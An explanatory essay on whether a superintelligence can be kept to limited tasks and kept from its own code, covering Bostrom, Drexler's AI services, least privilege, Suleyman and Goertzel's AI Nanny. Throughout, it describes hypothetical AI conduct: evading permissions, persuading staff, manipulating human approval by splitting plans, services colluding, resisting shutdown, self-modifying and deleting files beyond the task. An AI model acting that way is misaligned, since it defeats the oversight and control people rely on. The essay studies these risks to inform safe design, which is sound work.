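# Superintelligence without omnipotence: limiting an AI system's tasks and its access to its own code

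## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Some well-known writing on its dangers treats such a system as close to all-powerful, able to invent any technology it needs, persuade people to do anything and anticipate every countermeasure. Other writers reply that great intelligence does not imply such power. They argue that an AI could be far more capable than people, and could even run large parts of the world, while doing only the tasks its makers set and being unable to access its own code. Some critics answer that such limits would fail against a system that capable. Others say that a system could fall far short of omnipotence and still do irreversible harm.

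The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate. It compares a machine with people, without specifying how much the machine could do in absolute terms. Extra intelligence doesn't help in some tasks. For example, a careful child can always draw with a perfect player at noughts and crosses. Concluding that a machine that thinks far better than any human has almost unlimited power and knowledge requires a further premise, the omnipotence assumption. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), counts this assumption among the flaws in Bostrom's argument.

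Other writers use "superintelligence" differently. Heninger and Johnson, in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, mean a mind with arbitrarily much thinking power, limited only by the laws of physics, so that any limit on it also applies to anything weaker. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, looks forward to a "medical superintelligence" that is better than doctors at medicine and need not do much else. Under Bostrom's definition, that system is narrow, however good it gets at medicine.

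### What a system can do, and what it aims at

Suppose a travel firm wants an AI assistant that books trips and never touches its customers' savings. It could give the assistant a prepaid card with £2,000 on it and no other way to pay. Or it could connect the assistant to the customers' bank accounts and train it to leave the savings alone. The card is a capability limit, which restricts what the system can do, while the training shapes the system's aims. Bostrom calls these approaches capability control and motivation selection. The card should protect the savings even if the assistant picked up an odd aim in training, unless it finds another way to pay. If the firm relies on training instead, it has to be right about what the training produced, though good training should protect the savings even when the assistant can reach them.

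Commercial systems mix the two, sometimes within a single rule. A system's task scope is the set of actions, tools and resources it has authority to use for a job. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sets the scope largely through ranked instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. A message from OpenAI or the developer also lists the tools the model may call. If the travel firm leaves the payment tool off that list, the assistant cannot pay unless another tool gives it a way to do so. If the firm lists the tool and adds "only for trips under £500", the spending limit depends on the model's disposition to obey, and OpenAI concedes that its production models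 do not yet fully match the document. A model can also misread the job while staying within its authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes every file there.

A task can be narrow in scope and still never end. "Book a seat to Oslo on Friday for under £200" is a bounded task because the assistant can finish it with limited effort, time and resources, and more effort gains nothing once it has the seat. "Find the cheapest possible seat to Oslo" is endless because the assistant can always check another site or wait another hour for the price to drop. Endless tasks worry people mainly because they give a system a lasting reason to pursue instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any other goal, such as getting more money or computing power, or staying switched on.

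### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom sorts advanced AIs by how people would use them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue goals that may be long-term. These categories don't specify how powerful an AI is. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, cites his example of a pocket calculator as an oracle that is superhuman in one narrow field. It adds that an AI with an office job and no aim of controlling the world would count as a sovereign.

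The case for a limited AI mostly concerns genies. *Strategic AGI typology*, on Arbital, a website of reference articles on AI alignment, describes a genie as a "task-directed AGI" that pursues a series of limited-scope goals that its user sets. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities roughly as broad as a human's.) The typology has a separate entry for an AI that does not modify or improve itself and whose component algorithms its builders understand. An AI could take only small jobs and still rewrite itself between them, or pursue a vast, open-ended goal with fixed code. People who argue for a limited superintelligence usually want both restrictions, but an argument for one does not establish the other.

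Choosing a type from Bostrom's list also doesn't settle how capable the system is. *Superintelligence 15* reports his view that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle can supply blueprints for someone else to build, and a genie can be given the command "govern the country". He sees little difference between genies and sovereigns. He also thinks it is less obvious than it looks which types are safer, partly because a great deal depends on who gives an obedient machine its orders.

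### Two readings of "need not be omnipotent"

People use the sentence "a superintelligence need not be omnipotent" to make two separate claims.

On the design reading, the claim is that makers can build a system with real limits and still get most of what they wanted from it. Suleyman offers a current version of this claim. He proposes AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", with restricted autonomy and a focus on particular problems. His main evidence is a diagnostic system that solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where human doctors reach about 20% at best. That system is narrow and beats experts at one task. It is harder to say whether a system could be that good at nearly everything and stay within limits, and Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would contain an AI that keeps improving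 itself.

In a more ambitious version, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", the limited system manages the world. A useful term here is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine. Bostrom allowed that such a machine might go almost unnoticed in daily life, guaranteeing security or handling a few minimal tasks of government. Its tasks would be limited, but it would still need the power to stop rivals from overthrowing it, or it would not be a singleton.

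On the threat reading, the same sentence is a warning that a system does not have to be omnipotent to take control. An exchange in the comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay moves from one reading towards the other. Heninger and Johnson argue that no amount of intelligence can reliably predict chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. One commenter agreed that superintelligence is not omniscience but objected that this leaves ample room for intelligence above the human level. The commenter's example was an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart people working together, each at a hundred times human speed, which would be far ahead of humanity without knowing everything. This example is about superiority, but a takeover also requires the machine to win against people trying to stop it.

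Both readings can be true. Suppose a system needs a certain level of capability to take control against opposition. A single level is a simplification, because much depends on the system's tools and access. The design reading requires that makers can build something useful and keep it below that level. The threat reading requires only that the level is well short of omnipotence, so pointing out that a system won't be omnipotent doesn't answer it. Accepting both readings leaves open where the level is and whether the makers would notice they were getting close to it.

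### Three ways into the code

Keeping a present-day AI system away from its own code takes at least three separate precautions, because of how developers make and run such systems.

Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, the strengths of its connections, when the network makes mistakes, and the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When people then use the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools and memory and runs the model in a loop.

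Code access is the ability to read or change what determines a system's behaviour: its weights, its scaffold or the design of its successors. Self-modification is when a system changes its own weights, algorithm or scaffold.

A travel assistant that retrained itself every night on the day's complaints would have slightly different weights each morning. Researchers have built systems that do something close to this. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write the training data and instructions for its own update, which ordinary training then carried out. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model with 27 billion weights write new values for them directly, without training. They gave it access to its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a limited number of chances to run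 itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. A smaller model from the same family, given the same tools, reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In both studies, the researchers had given the model a way to change its weights. Fan and colleagues note that in ordinary use, a user who talks to a model can change only its prompt.

Changing the scaffold takes much less work than changing the weights. The travel assistant might add the line "check the budget airlines first" to a file of notes that it reads before each job, or write a small fare-comparison program and save it for next time. Its weights stay the same. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more. They argue that an auditor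 who checks only whether the model has changed will miss changes to the scaffold. They propose an experiment to measure how much this matters but do not run it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort the whole research field by whether the weights or the scaffold change. They describe changes to the weights as slower and more lasting, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to undo. They also say that the scaffold enforces constraints, besides supplying tools and context. A system that can edit its scaffold may therefore be able to edit its own task scope.

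An AI system can also help build its successor, which changes neither its own weights nor its own scaffold. For example, the travel assistant's maker might ask it to write some of the training software for next year's model. Such work is already routine at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. That September, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the company's figure for research and development as a whole. The end point of the trend is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Anthropic defines it as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.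 In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that would begin once machines could design more capable successors. Denying a running system access to its own files does not prevent it from helping to build a successor, because the successor's code belongs to a different system.

### The views, and the questions that divide them

Davis and Suleyman both want AI that people keep within bounds, although Davis starts from doubts about how much power intelligence brings and Suleyman from what kind of AI the world should want. Goertzel would give a limited system a very large job. On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, holds that even an oracle needs goals in order to decide how to think, so that "it only answers questions" is less of a limit than it sounds. Bostrom takes limits seriously as one set of tools and doubts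 that they are enough. Holders of the threat reading may grant almost everything that Davis says about omnipotence and remain just as worried. Four questions separate these people:

- How much power and foresight does intelligence give, once a system has to deal with physical resources, slow experiments, unpredictable events and people who resist it?
- Can makers give a task a real end, so that a capable system finishes the job and stops, or does some reason to carry on always remain?
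- Does withholding code prevent self-improvement, given that weights, scaffold and successors are separate routes to it?
- Do limits that look sound on paper hold in practice, against ordinary bugs, careless users, commercial pressure and a system that may be able to find its way round them?

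## The case for building AI around limited tasks

Most of what people want from a very capable AI is separate jobs, such as translating a novel, making a diagnosis, designing a bridge or finding a molecule that blocks one enzyme. Each has a customer, a budget and an end. The case for limited AI starts from the idea that a machine could do such jobs far better than people without being put in charge of anything else. Its defenders disagree about whether the limit should apply to the most dangerous machinery, to each job, to the access a system gets, or to a whole field such as medicine.

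### Keeping dangerous machinery in ordinary software

The shortest version of this case is about a page long, in Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Davis accepts that a general AI could be dangerous and recommends some common-sense engineering before anyone gets close to building one. He says programs with great physical power, such as those that control the power grid or nuclear bombs, should be "conventional programs whose behavior is very well understood".

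Suppose an electricity company buys a superintelligent forecaster. It predicts that demand in the north will peak at six o'clock and recommends that the control room bring another line into use. The company's existing program still controls the breakers and rejects any instruction that would overload a line, whatever its source. The company gets better forecasts, and a bad forecast can do only as much harm as the existing program allows. That harm could still be large, since the control room might trust the forecast and leave a city short of power.

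Davis adds that the owners of these programs must protect them from sabotage by AIs, just as they already have to protect them from human saboteurs, and that the problems "are not very different". His argument depends heavily on this comparison, which is reasonable if an AI attacker resembles a very skilled human one. Davis expects that it would, because he doubts that intelligence brings anything like omnipotence.

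He also wants to limit spending, and argues that nobody should write a program that acts as if it has "a blank check to spend all the resources of the world", whether to prove a theorem or to make paperclips. He is responding to Bostrom's scenario of a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal by taking over everything that might help. A machine with a fixed budget would have to stop when the money ran out, whatever its goal, unless it found a way to raise more.

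Davis also thinks every machine should have an off switch, and that a machine with any tendency towards self-preservation should have one "that it cannot block". He considers this easy because the people who build a robot can put a device inside it, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a signal. He mentions a small grenade as a more dramatic option. The builders can probably also keep the robot from finding out how the device works. This is the closest Davis comes to discussing code access. He puts one component beyond the machine's reach but proposes no general rule against a machine reading or changing its own code. His design also suits a robot better than a model that runs in several data centres, where the operator would need a way to cut off every copy.

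In addition to these limits, Davis would give the AI a minimal ethical rule. Its makers would name some admirable dead people whose biographies the AI has read and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people must be dead so that the AI cannot influence their opinions. Because "something can always go wrong", Davis also does not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

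### General ability without a general agent

Davis describes what to build around a superintelligence but leaves open what the superintelligence itself would be. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives a detailed answer. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, worked across the hall from Bostrom. He thought discussions of superintelligence had gone wrong by picturing a single mind with its own goals, and he proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services.

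A service, in his sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Services typically aim to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". For example, a translation service gets a novel and a certain amount of computing time, and its job ends when it has translated the last page.

Drexler argues that a collection of limited AI services could add up to general intelligence, because general intelligence amounts to the ability to develop new abilities, and developing an ability can itself be a service. If no existing service does what a client wants, a group of development services can work out what the client is asking for, then design, train, test and release a new system. By repeating this for one task after another, the collection can come to cover nearly every task, although each member does only its own. Drexler calls the result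 "a pool of functionality" and denies that it is an agent. Similarly, in a large city one person can mend a boiler, another can set a broken leg, and people can train for a trade that the city lacks, but no single resident can do everything.

Building AI around limited tasks depends on separating learning from performing. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and a senior surgeon intelligent for performing well. A person combines the two abilities, but software developers routinely separate them. They collect experience from thousands of copies of a system, use it to train an improved version in one place, test that version and release it as a fixed product. A deployed service therefore doesn't need to be able to change itself. AI technology as a whole would still improve, perhaps very fast, but the improvement would happen in the development services.

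Drexler also separates how much a system knows from how much it does. His favourite example is translation. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he pointed out that a translator does better work if it understands chemistry, history and human motives, so the ideal translator would know practically everything. Yet it would remain "a mathematical function of type character string to character string", taking in text and returning text for each customer in turn. Training such a system for quality and low cost also pushes it away from anything off the task, because a translator that used computing time to plan for its own survival would be slower and more expensive than one that didn't. This pressure would do little, however, against a habit that uses almost no computing time or appears only rarely.

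This approach still allows agents. Drexler is inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, pursues goals and interacts with the world, so a self-driving car counts. He wants such agents to be products with bounded jobs and sees no need for one that takes on every task.

### A drug, one service at a time

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once described what might happen if someone told a superintelligence to cure cancer. It might steal resources, let robotic laboratories spread at the expense of the living world, or kidnap people to experiment on, because the instruction excludes none of these. Drexler replies that there is no good reason to organise medical research as one enormous task for one machine. Developing a single treatment already draws on many separate skills, and AI could take over the parts one by one. A company that wants a drug for an inherited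 kidney disease might divide the work like this:

| Service | Its job | Its limit | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target search | Rank twenty proteins that a drug might usefully block | One week of computing | Scientists choose two |
| Molecule design | Propose 500 molecules, with estimates of side effects and ease of manufacture | A fixed computing budget and no access to a laboratory | Scientists choose fifty to make |
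| Criticism | Find faults in the proposed molecules | One report per batch | The same scientists read it |
| Laboratory work | Make and test the fifty molecules | A set list of chemicals and machines | Managers decide whether to pay for animal tests |
| Trial design | Draft three plans that differ in size, cost and risk | One draft per request | An ethics board and a regulator approve or refuse |
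| Trial monitoring | Compare patients' results with the plan and flag harm | Ends with the trial | Doctors can stop the trial |

Curing the disease is the aim of the people who run the company, and none of the services here has it as a job. The molecule designer's job ends when it delivers a list, so a bigger laboratory would not help it. If the company discovers that it cannot predict which molecules damage the kidneys, it asks for a new service to predict this, gets a tested program and adds a row to the table.

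Drexler identifies three parts of medical research that need strong human oversight: spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. Laws and institutional rules often require this oversight already, so he counts it as part of the job rather than an obstacle to it. He also thinks AI could improve oversight. One service could describe each research plan by its likely effects on people, and another could predict which parts people would object to, so that reviewers could spend their limited time on those parts.

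An AI system that only gives advice can still steer the people who listen to it. To remove the incentive to do so, Drexler proposes scoring the adviser on how well a plan would turn out *given that it is adopted*. Suppose a trial plan is worth 10 points if a company adopts it, and there is a 50% chance that it will. If developers score the adviser on actual results, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5. By playing down the side effects, it could raise the chance of adoption to 90% and its expected score to 9. Under Drexler's method, the expected score is 10 however likely adoption is, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating anyone. The method requires an honest estimate of how each plan would turn out. Drexler also warns that if several advisers compete for customers, the customers may choose the most appealing advice rather than the best.

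The services might also cover for one another, or collectively behave like the single agent that the scheme was supposed to avoid. Drexler proposes making them different and setting some against others, as with the designer and the critic in the table. He thinks deceptive cooperation would need peculiar and fragile conditions. But he writes that the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" need more study, and that services reduce the problem of controlling a general AI agent without solving it. Services could also make such an agent easier to build, and give great capabilities to people with bad intentions.

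### What language models changed

Drexler had pictured specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could later translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he revisited his scheme and concluded that it still described the world fairly well. The important change was that a general model could fill a narrow role if developers trained it further for that role or gave it suitable instructions.

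In the kidney example, one model might now fill every row of the table. The copies would differ much more in their instructions and tools than in their underlying abilities. This makes the arrangement far cheaper to set up, but it also weakens one of the safeguards, since a designer and a critic with the same weights may share blind spots. Drexler replies that developers can make copies differ through training and prompts, and can prevent them from sharing a memory.

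He also accepted that language models had undercut much of his earlier argument that an all-purpose agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents now seemed easier to develop than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though he saw little need for them. He also noted that a language model with no goals of its own can play a character that has goals, including one that proposes plans for world conquest, if prompted to.

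Drexler still thought that a single powerful agent would be riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents, which he had started to call an "open agency". He expected the main threat to be people misusing AI through irresponsibility, malice or a desire for power.

### Access that fits the job

If one model can play any role, much of the safety has to come from limiting what each copy can access. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still transform the world. They object to the word "intelligence" because it conflates capability with power, and they call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts that have "clouded our ability to reason clearly about a world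 with advanced AI" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

A system's capability is what it can work out or perform, while its power is what it can change in the world. Two copies of the same model have the same capability, but one that can send orders to a hospital pharmacy has much more power than one that chats with a student about chemistry. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that human power comes from the use of tools, not from raw intelligence. If the same is true of machines, then the people who decide which tools a machine gets also largely decide how powerful it is. They can limit its power without reducing the capability that customers pay for.

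The essay's list of controls includes least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that every user and program should have only the access its current job requires. Under this rule, a hospital's appointment assistant could see which slots are free and write one booking into the calendar, and its permission to write would lapse once it had made the booking. It couldn't send messages outside the hospital or create accounts for other programs. It also couldn't open medical records, so the hospital wouldn't need to know whether it had an unusual interest in them.

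The essay's other controls cover what least privilege misses. The hospital could monitor the assistant as it works and audit its bookings afterwards. A circuit breaker could cut it off automatically if it tried to make a thousand bookings in a minute. A fail-safe would leave the calendar as it was if the assistant crashed halfway through a booking. Engineers could use formal verification on small, critical software, such as the program that grants the permissions, to prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

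Least privilege gives less protection as the job gets larger. The appointment assistant needs very little access, but a system that runs the whole hospital needs access to nearly everything, so the rule would barely restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach therefore needs something like Drexler's small jobs to work.

There is reason to expect that people will get the chance to set these limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products companies build with it, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products and adapting to them. He sees a big gap between models and products. For example, someone has to connect a model to a pharmacy before it can order drugs, and that is a natural time to ask what it should be able to order. In the future that *AI as Normal Technology* describes,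 people and organisations mainly keep control, and working with AI and controlling it makes up a growing share of people's jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather make society resilient than restrict who can have AI, because they think such restrictions create single points of failure and concentrate power. In their view, safety should come from many ordinary controls in many places.

### A superintelligence for each field

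Suleyman is the only one of these writers who runs a large AI developer. His "humanist superintelligence" would be very capable and usually specific to one domain. He says Microsoft is not building "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

His reason is that a series of focused superintelligences "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a general one. He distinguishes containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. A system that keeps improving itself would have to be contained and aligned constantly and for ever, and every laboratory and government in the world would have to take part. A system for medical diagnosis should be easier to contain and align, because it needs patients' notes and a way of ordering tests but not a bank account. Testers can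 also check it against a large but recognisable set of cases.

Suleyman doesn't explain why a very capable system would stay narrow, but Drexler's point about translation supports him. First-rate diagnosis requires knowledge of chemistry, diet, work, and why patients lie about their drinking, so a system that did it would need broad knowledge for a narrow task. Suleyman's own example, Microsoft's diagnostic system, may already work this way. He calls it an "orchestrator", the usual word for software that directs other models. If those models are general, the narrowness comes from the software around them, and somebody with access to that software could widen the task.

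Two of his three favourite applications are also hard to think of as narrow. The exception is medicine, a recognisable field. He wants an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which covers a large part of life. He also hopes that AI will help produce cheap clean energy by designing materials and batteries, improving supply chains and making fusion work. A task that broad would have to be split into many smaller ones, as in the kidney example, before a limit on the domain restricted the AI very much.

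Microsoft has since put some of this into a draft set of rules, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and asked for public comment on it in September 2026. The draft runs to 37 pages, concentrates on human control over superintelligence, and is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions by models (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). A written ban becomes a capability limit only if engineers also remove the means of breaking it, and Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their trust in limits of that kind.

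Microsoft AI's website features a mixture of products. Its models for transcribing speech, making images and generating voices are services almost exactly as Drexler defined them, but it also features a model for reasoning about complex problems and an "agentic" coding model, which carries out work in several steps with tools. Ali Farhadi now leads the superintelligence team that Suleyman set up and first led himself. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) interviewed Farhadi about building the company's own frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability) and tuning them for specific industries. His long-term mission is for Microsoft to be self-sufficient in AI. Tuning models for industries is the kind of specialisation Drexler described in 2023, where developers start with a powerful general model and narrow it. Microsoft would still own the general model, so the limit on each industry's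 version would last as long as the company chose to keep it.

### What the case takes for granted

All these proposals depend on the assumption that useful work can be divided into jobs that have an end, and that little is lost by dividing it. Hospitals, factories and research laboratories already divide their work, which is good evidence that the assumption holds for a wide range of tasks. It is less likely to hold when every part of the work depends on every other part from hour to hour, as when a government handles a financial crisis.

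These arguments also depend on the assumption that a system's power comes mainly through access that people grant, and that a very capable system cannot easily get more for itself. But such a system might try to persuade an employee, find a flaw in the software that enforces its permissions, or earn money and hire help. Davis says explicitly that protecting the power grid from an AI is much like protecting it from a human attacker. The other arguments depend on something similar being true of calendars, laboratories and bank accounts.

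People must also be able to tell whether a system is staying within its limits. This is simple for a booking assistant, but harder when the system's work is too advanced for its overseers to follow, or when a hundred services each stay within their limits and together produce a result nobody asked for.

Finally, owners have to keep the limits in place even when they would gain by loosening them. Drexler thinks the temptation to loosen them is weak for the biggest decisions, because AI can offer excellent options without choosing among them, and senior people like to keep their authority. But Suleyman writes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely, and that dealing with this will take coordination between companies and governments. It is also not enough for most developers to be careful. Davis worries that "some foolish or malicious person" might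 build a superintelligence that has no moral sense and controls its own off switch.

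## Proposals for a limited AI that manages the world

A company that splits its work into small jobs and gives each job only the access it needs makes its own AI safer, but it doesn't stop others from building a dangerous one. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call such measures local because they govern only one system. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth, and some writers would achieve that by putting a single AI in charge of the world while limiting it in other ways.

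### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known proposal is Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argues that technology keeps making mass destruction cheaper, that nobody can halt technological progress, and that governments are too slow to monitor it. He hopes for an eventual "Singularity", a transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than people, but nobody knows how to build such machines so that they reliably stay friendly. He therefore suggests the easier project of building a less powerful AI to keep order while people work on that problem.

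The Nanny would be "mildly superhuman", which Goertzel explains as perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world, and to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings. It would also control a huge number of robots. It would have an explicit list of goals and choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them.

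To keep it as it is, the Nanny would have strong inhibitions against modifying its goals and against rapidly modifying its general intelligence. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food and housing, and prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do so. It should avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misinterpreting its goals. It would have to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. A later journal article, Goertzel (2012), *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

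The hospital appointment assistant described earlier was safe, whatever its aims, because it had very little access. The Nanny has access to nearly everything, and all its limits are goals except its starting level of intelligence. Goertzel's sketch includes an inhibition against making certain changes to the Nanny's own code, but no barrier between the Nanny and that code.

Goertzel does not specify how much weight an inhibition has against the Nanny's other goals, and that weight determines how much the inhibition restrains it. Suppose that each death prevented adds one point and a forbidden upgrade subtracts a million. A Nanny that expected the upgrade to save two million lives would go ahead with it. If the inhibition were absolute, the Nanny would have to forgo the upgrade and let those people die.

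Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that a superhuman AI would look for ways around hard-wired rules that obstructed its final goals. The inhibitions Goertzel proposed are among the Nanny's goals, so this objection does not quite apply to them, but the problem of weights does.

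Goertzel also doubted that the AIs people build would pursue instrumental goals such as acquiring resources. He accepted that resources and the like are useful for a wide range of goals, but thought the usual argument depends on AIs arising through a process like natural selection rather than careful engineering. In the Nanny essay he added that the argument applies to AIs competing with rough equals, which the Nanny would not have. But his design also gives the Nanny the goal of staying more powerful than anyone else for 200 years, so it would seek from the start the dominance that other writers fear an AI would come to pursue as a means to other ends.

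### The same job without general intelligence

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* starts from the problem that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and therefore hard to control. Turchin instead proposes a global surveillance state run with narrow AI, whose power would come from large amounts of data and other resources rather than from general problem-solving ability.

Turchin's "AI Police" would identify every laboratory and researcher able to build a superintelligence, install monitoring in each research centre, and look for early signs of trouble. His model is New Orleans, where software from the company Palantir used people's activity on social networks to pick out potential criminals for closer monitoring. Turchin says that intelligence agencies already do all this, and that the main difference is that the AI Police would have no blind spots.

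Someone would first have to gain enough power to police the world. Turchin thinks this would most likely be an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China, using narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take over the world. The service would also have to know that it had this lead. His example is the machine Alan Turing built to help break Germany's Enigma code. The Allies could read German messages, and could infer that Germany had no similar machine because it had not switched to harder codes. A state with that kind of advantage might locate all of its enemy's nuclear weapons and force the enemy to accept inspections without a war. The state would then take control, set up the AI Police, and either ban advanced AI or allow it to develop slowly.

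Turchin does not recommend this plan, which he calls potentially dangerous and immoral. He says it would mean "starting a war against the whole world" without an overwhelming advantage. He would much prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee on global risks, although he thinks the committee would still need AI Police. He also expects that a state attempting such a takeover would more likely be pursuing nationalist aims than trying to prevent superintelligence.

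Turchin and colleagues later described four levels of Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. The second is a large international system that relies on stored knowledge, or perhaps a copy of a human mind running on fast computers. The third is a network of narrow AI police, and the fourth is Goertzel's version. Turchin's group hopes for a system strong enough to control other people's research but weak enough for people to control. They suggest making it too big to escape onto the internet and building it from many opaque neural networks, so that it would be hard for the system to improve itself. The opacity would also make it harder for people to check what it was doing.

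Turchin's case for narrow AI relied on a trend he saw in about 2018, when narrow AI was advancing faster than general AI. General models can now fill narrow roles, so a state that wanted AI Police would probably take a general model and restrict it, which would bring back some of the problems Turchin wanted to avoid.

### What a cap on intelligence leaves unsolved

Within weeks of the publication of Goertzel's plan, a user called jimrandomh made a short and effective criticism of it on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *LINK*, a post by Althaus (2011). He liked the idea of temporarily freezing an AI's intelligence during development and testing, but argued that giving a capped AI full control of the world involves most of the difficulty of building an uncapped one.

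One reason is that a goal with fixed wording applies differently as the world changes. For example, the Nanny has to prevent involuntary human death. Suppose that a century after its launch, some people live partly as software. The Nanny would have to decide whether it is a death when a company deletes an old backup of someone, and whether a man's thousand copies of himself count as a thousand people when it works out what the majority would oppose. Its programmers could hardly have settled such questions in advance, and the Nanny could drift far from their intentions even if the wording of its goals stayed the same.

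Goertzel responds to the fear that the Nanny would change its goals. He sees no reason why a system built to pursue certain goals would become greedy or selfish, and says that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology. He may well be right, but his argument does not address a system that keeps its goals and applies them to a world its designers did not foresee.

The rule about majority opposition has another weakness. According to jimrandomh, whether people object to an action depends heavily on its presentation, which the AI could manipulate. An action might be too complicated for people to understand, or the AI might break it into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose the Nanny were trying to end private medical research. It could tighten safety inspections one year, raise insurance requirements the next and later offer researchers better jobs elsewhere. Each step might win a majority,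 even if most people would have rejected the whole plan. People might also come to trust the Nanny so much that they stopped objecting to anything.

Openness to correction has a similar problem, since people can talk a system out of a good interpretation as well as a bad one. Jimrandomh suggests that it might work if the Nanny took advice only from a small group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided they stayed sane and kept their values as they aged. He also asks how the Nanny could suppress threatening technology while preparing to hand over to a better AI, which would itself be threatening and would need research and prototypes. Another commenter replies that Goertzel probably meant only *unauthorised* technology, in which case the Nanny, or whoever directs it, would decide who may work on its replacement.

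Turchin and colleagues report a broader objection from Muehlhauser and Salamon, that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI. Goertzel finds it implausible that the Nanny would be as hard to build as a self-improving AI. He says that keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself raises deep problems of its own, which a Nanny that never does so would avoid. That makes the task easier, but the makers still have to give the Nanny the right goals, and Goertzel admits that this is a tough problem with no perfect solution. He wants people to get a feel for how the system behaves before giving it much power. When asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it, he offers no remedy.

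He also expected the job to be easier with an AI that has explicit goals than with one whose inner workings its designers poorly understand. Today's leading models get their aims from training, so they are closer to the harder case.

### Living under the Nanny

Even a Nanny that worked as intended would watch everyone, and could stop anyone from developing a technology it considered threatening. Goertzel agrees that this is "odious" and says that much of his personality rebels against it. He argues that government is odious too, but that without government armed gangs would probably impose something worse. He asks critics for a less odious alternative that is still moderately realistic.

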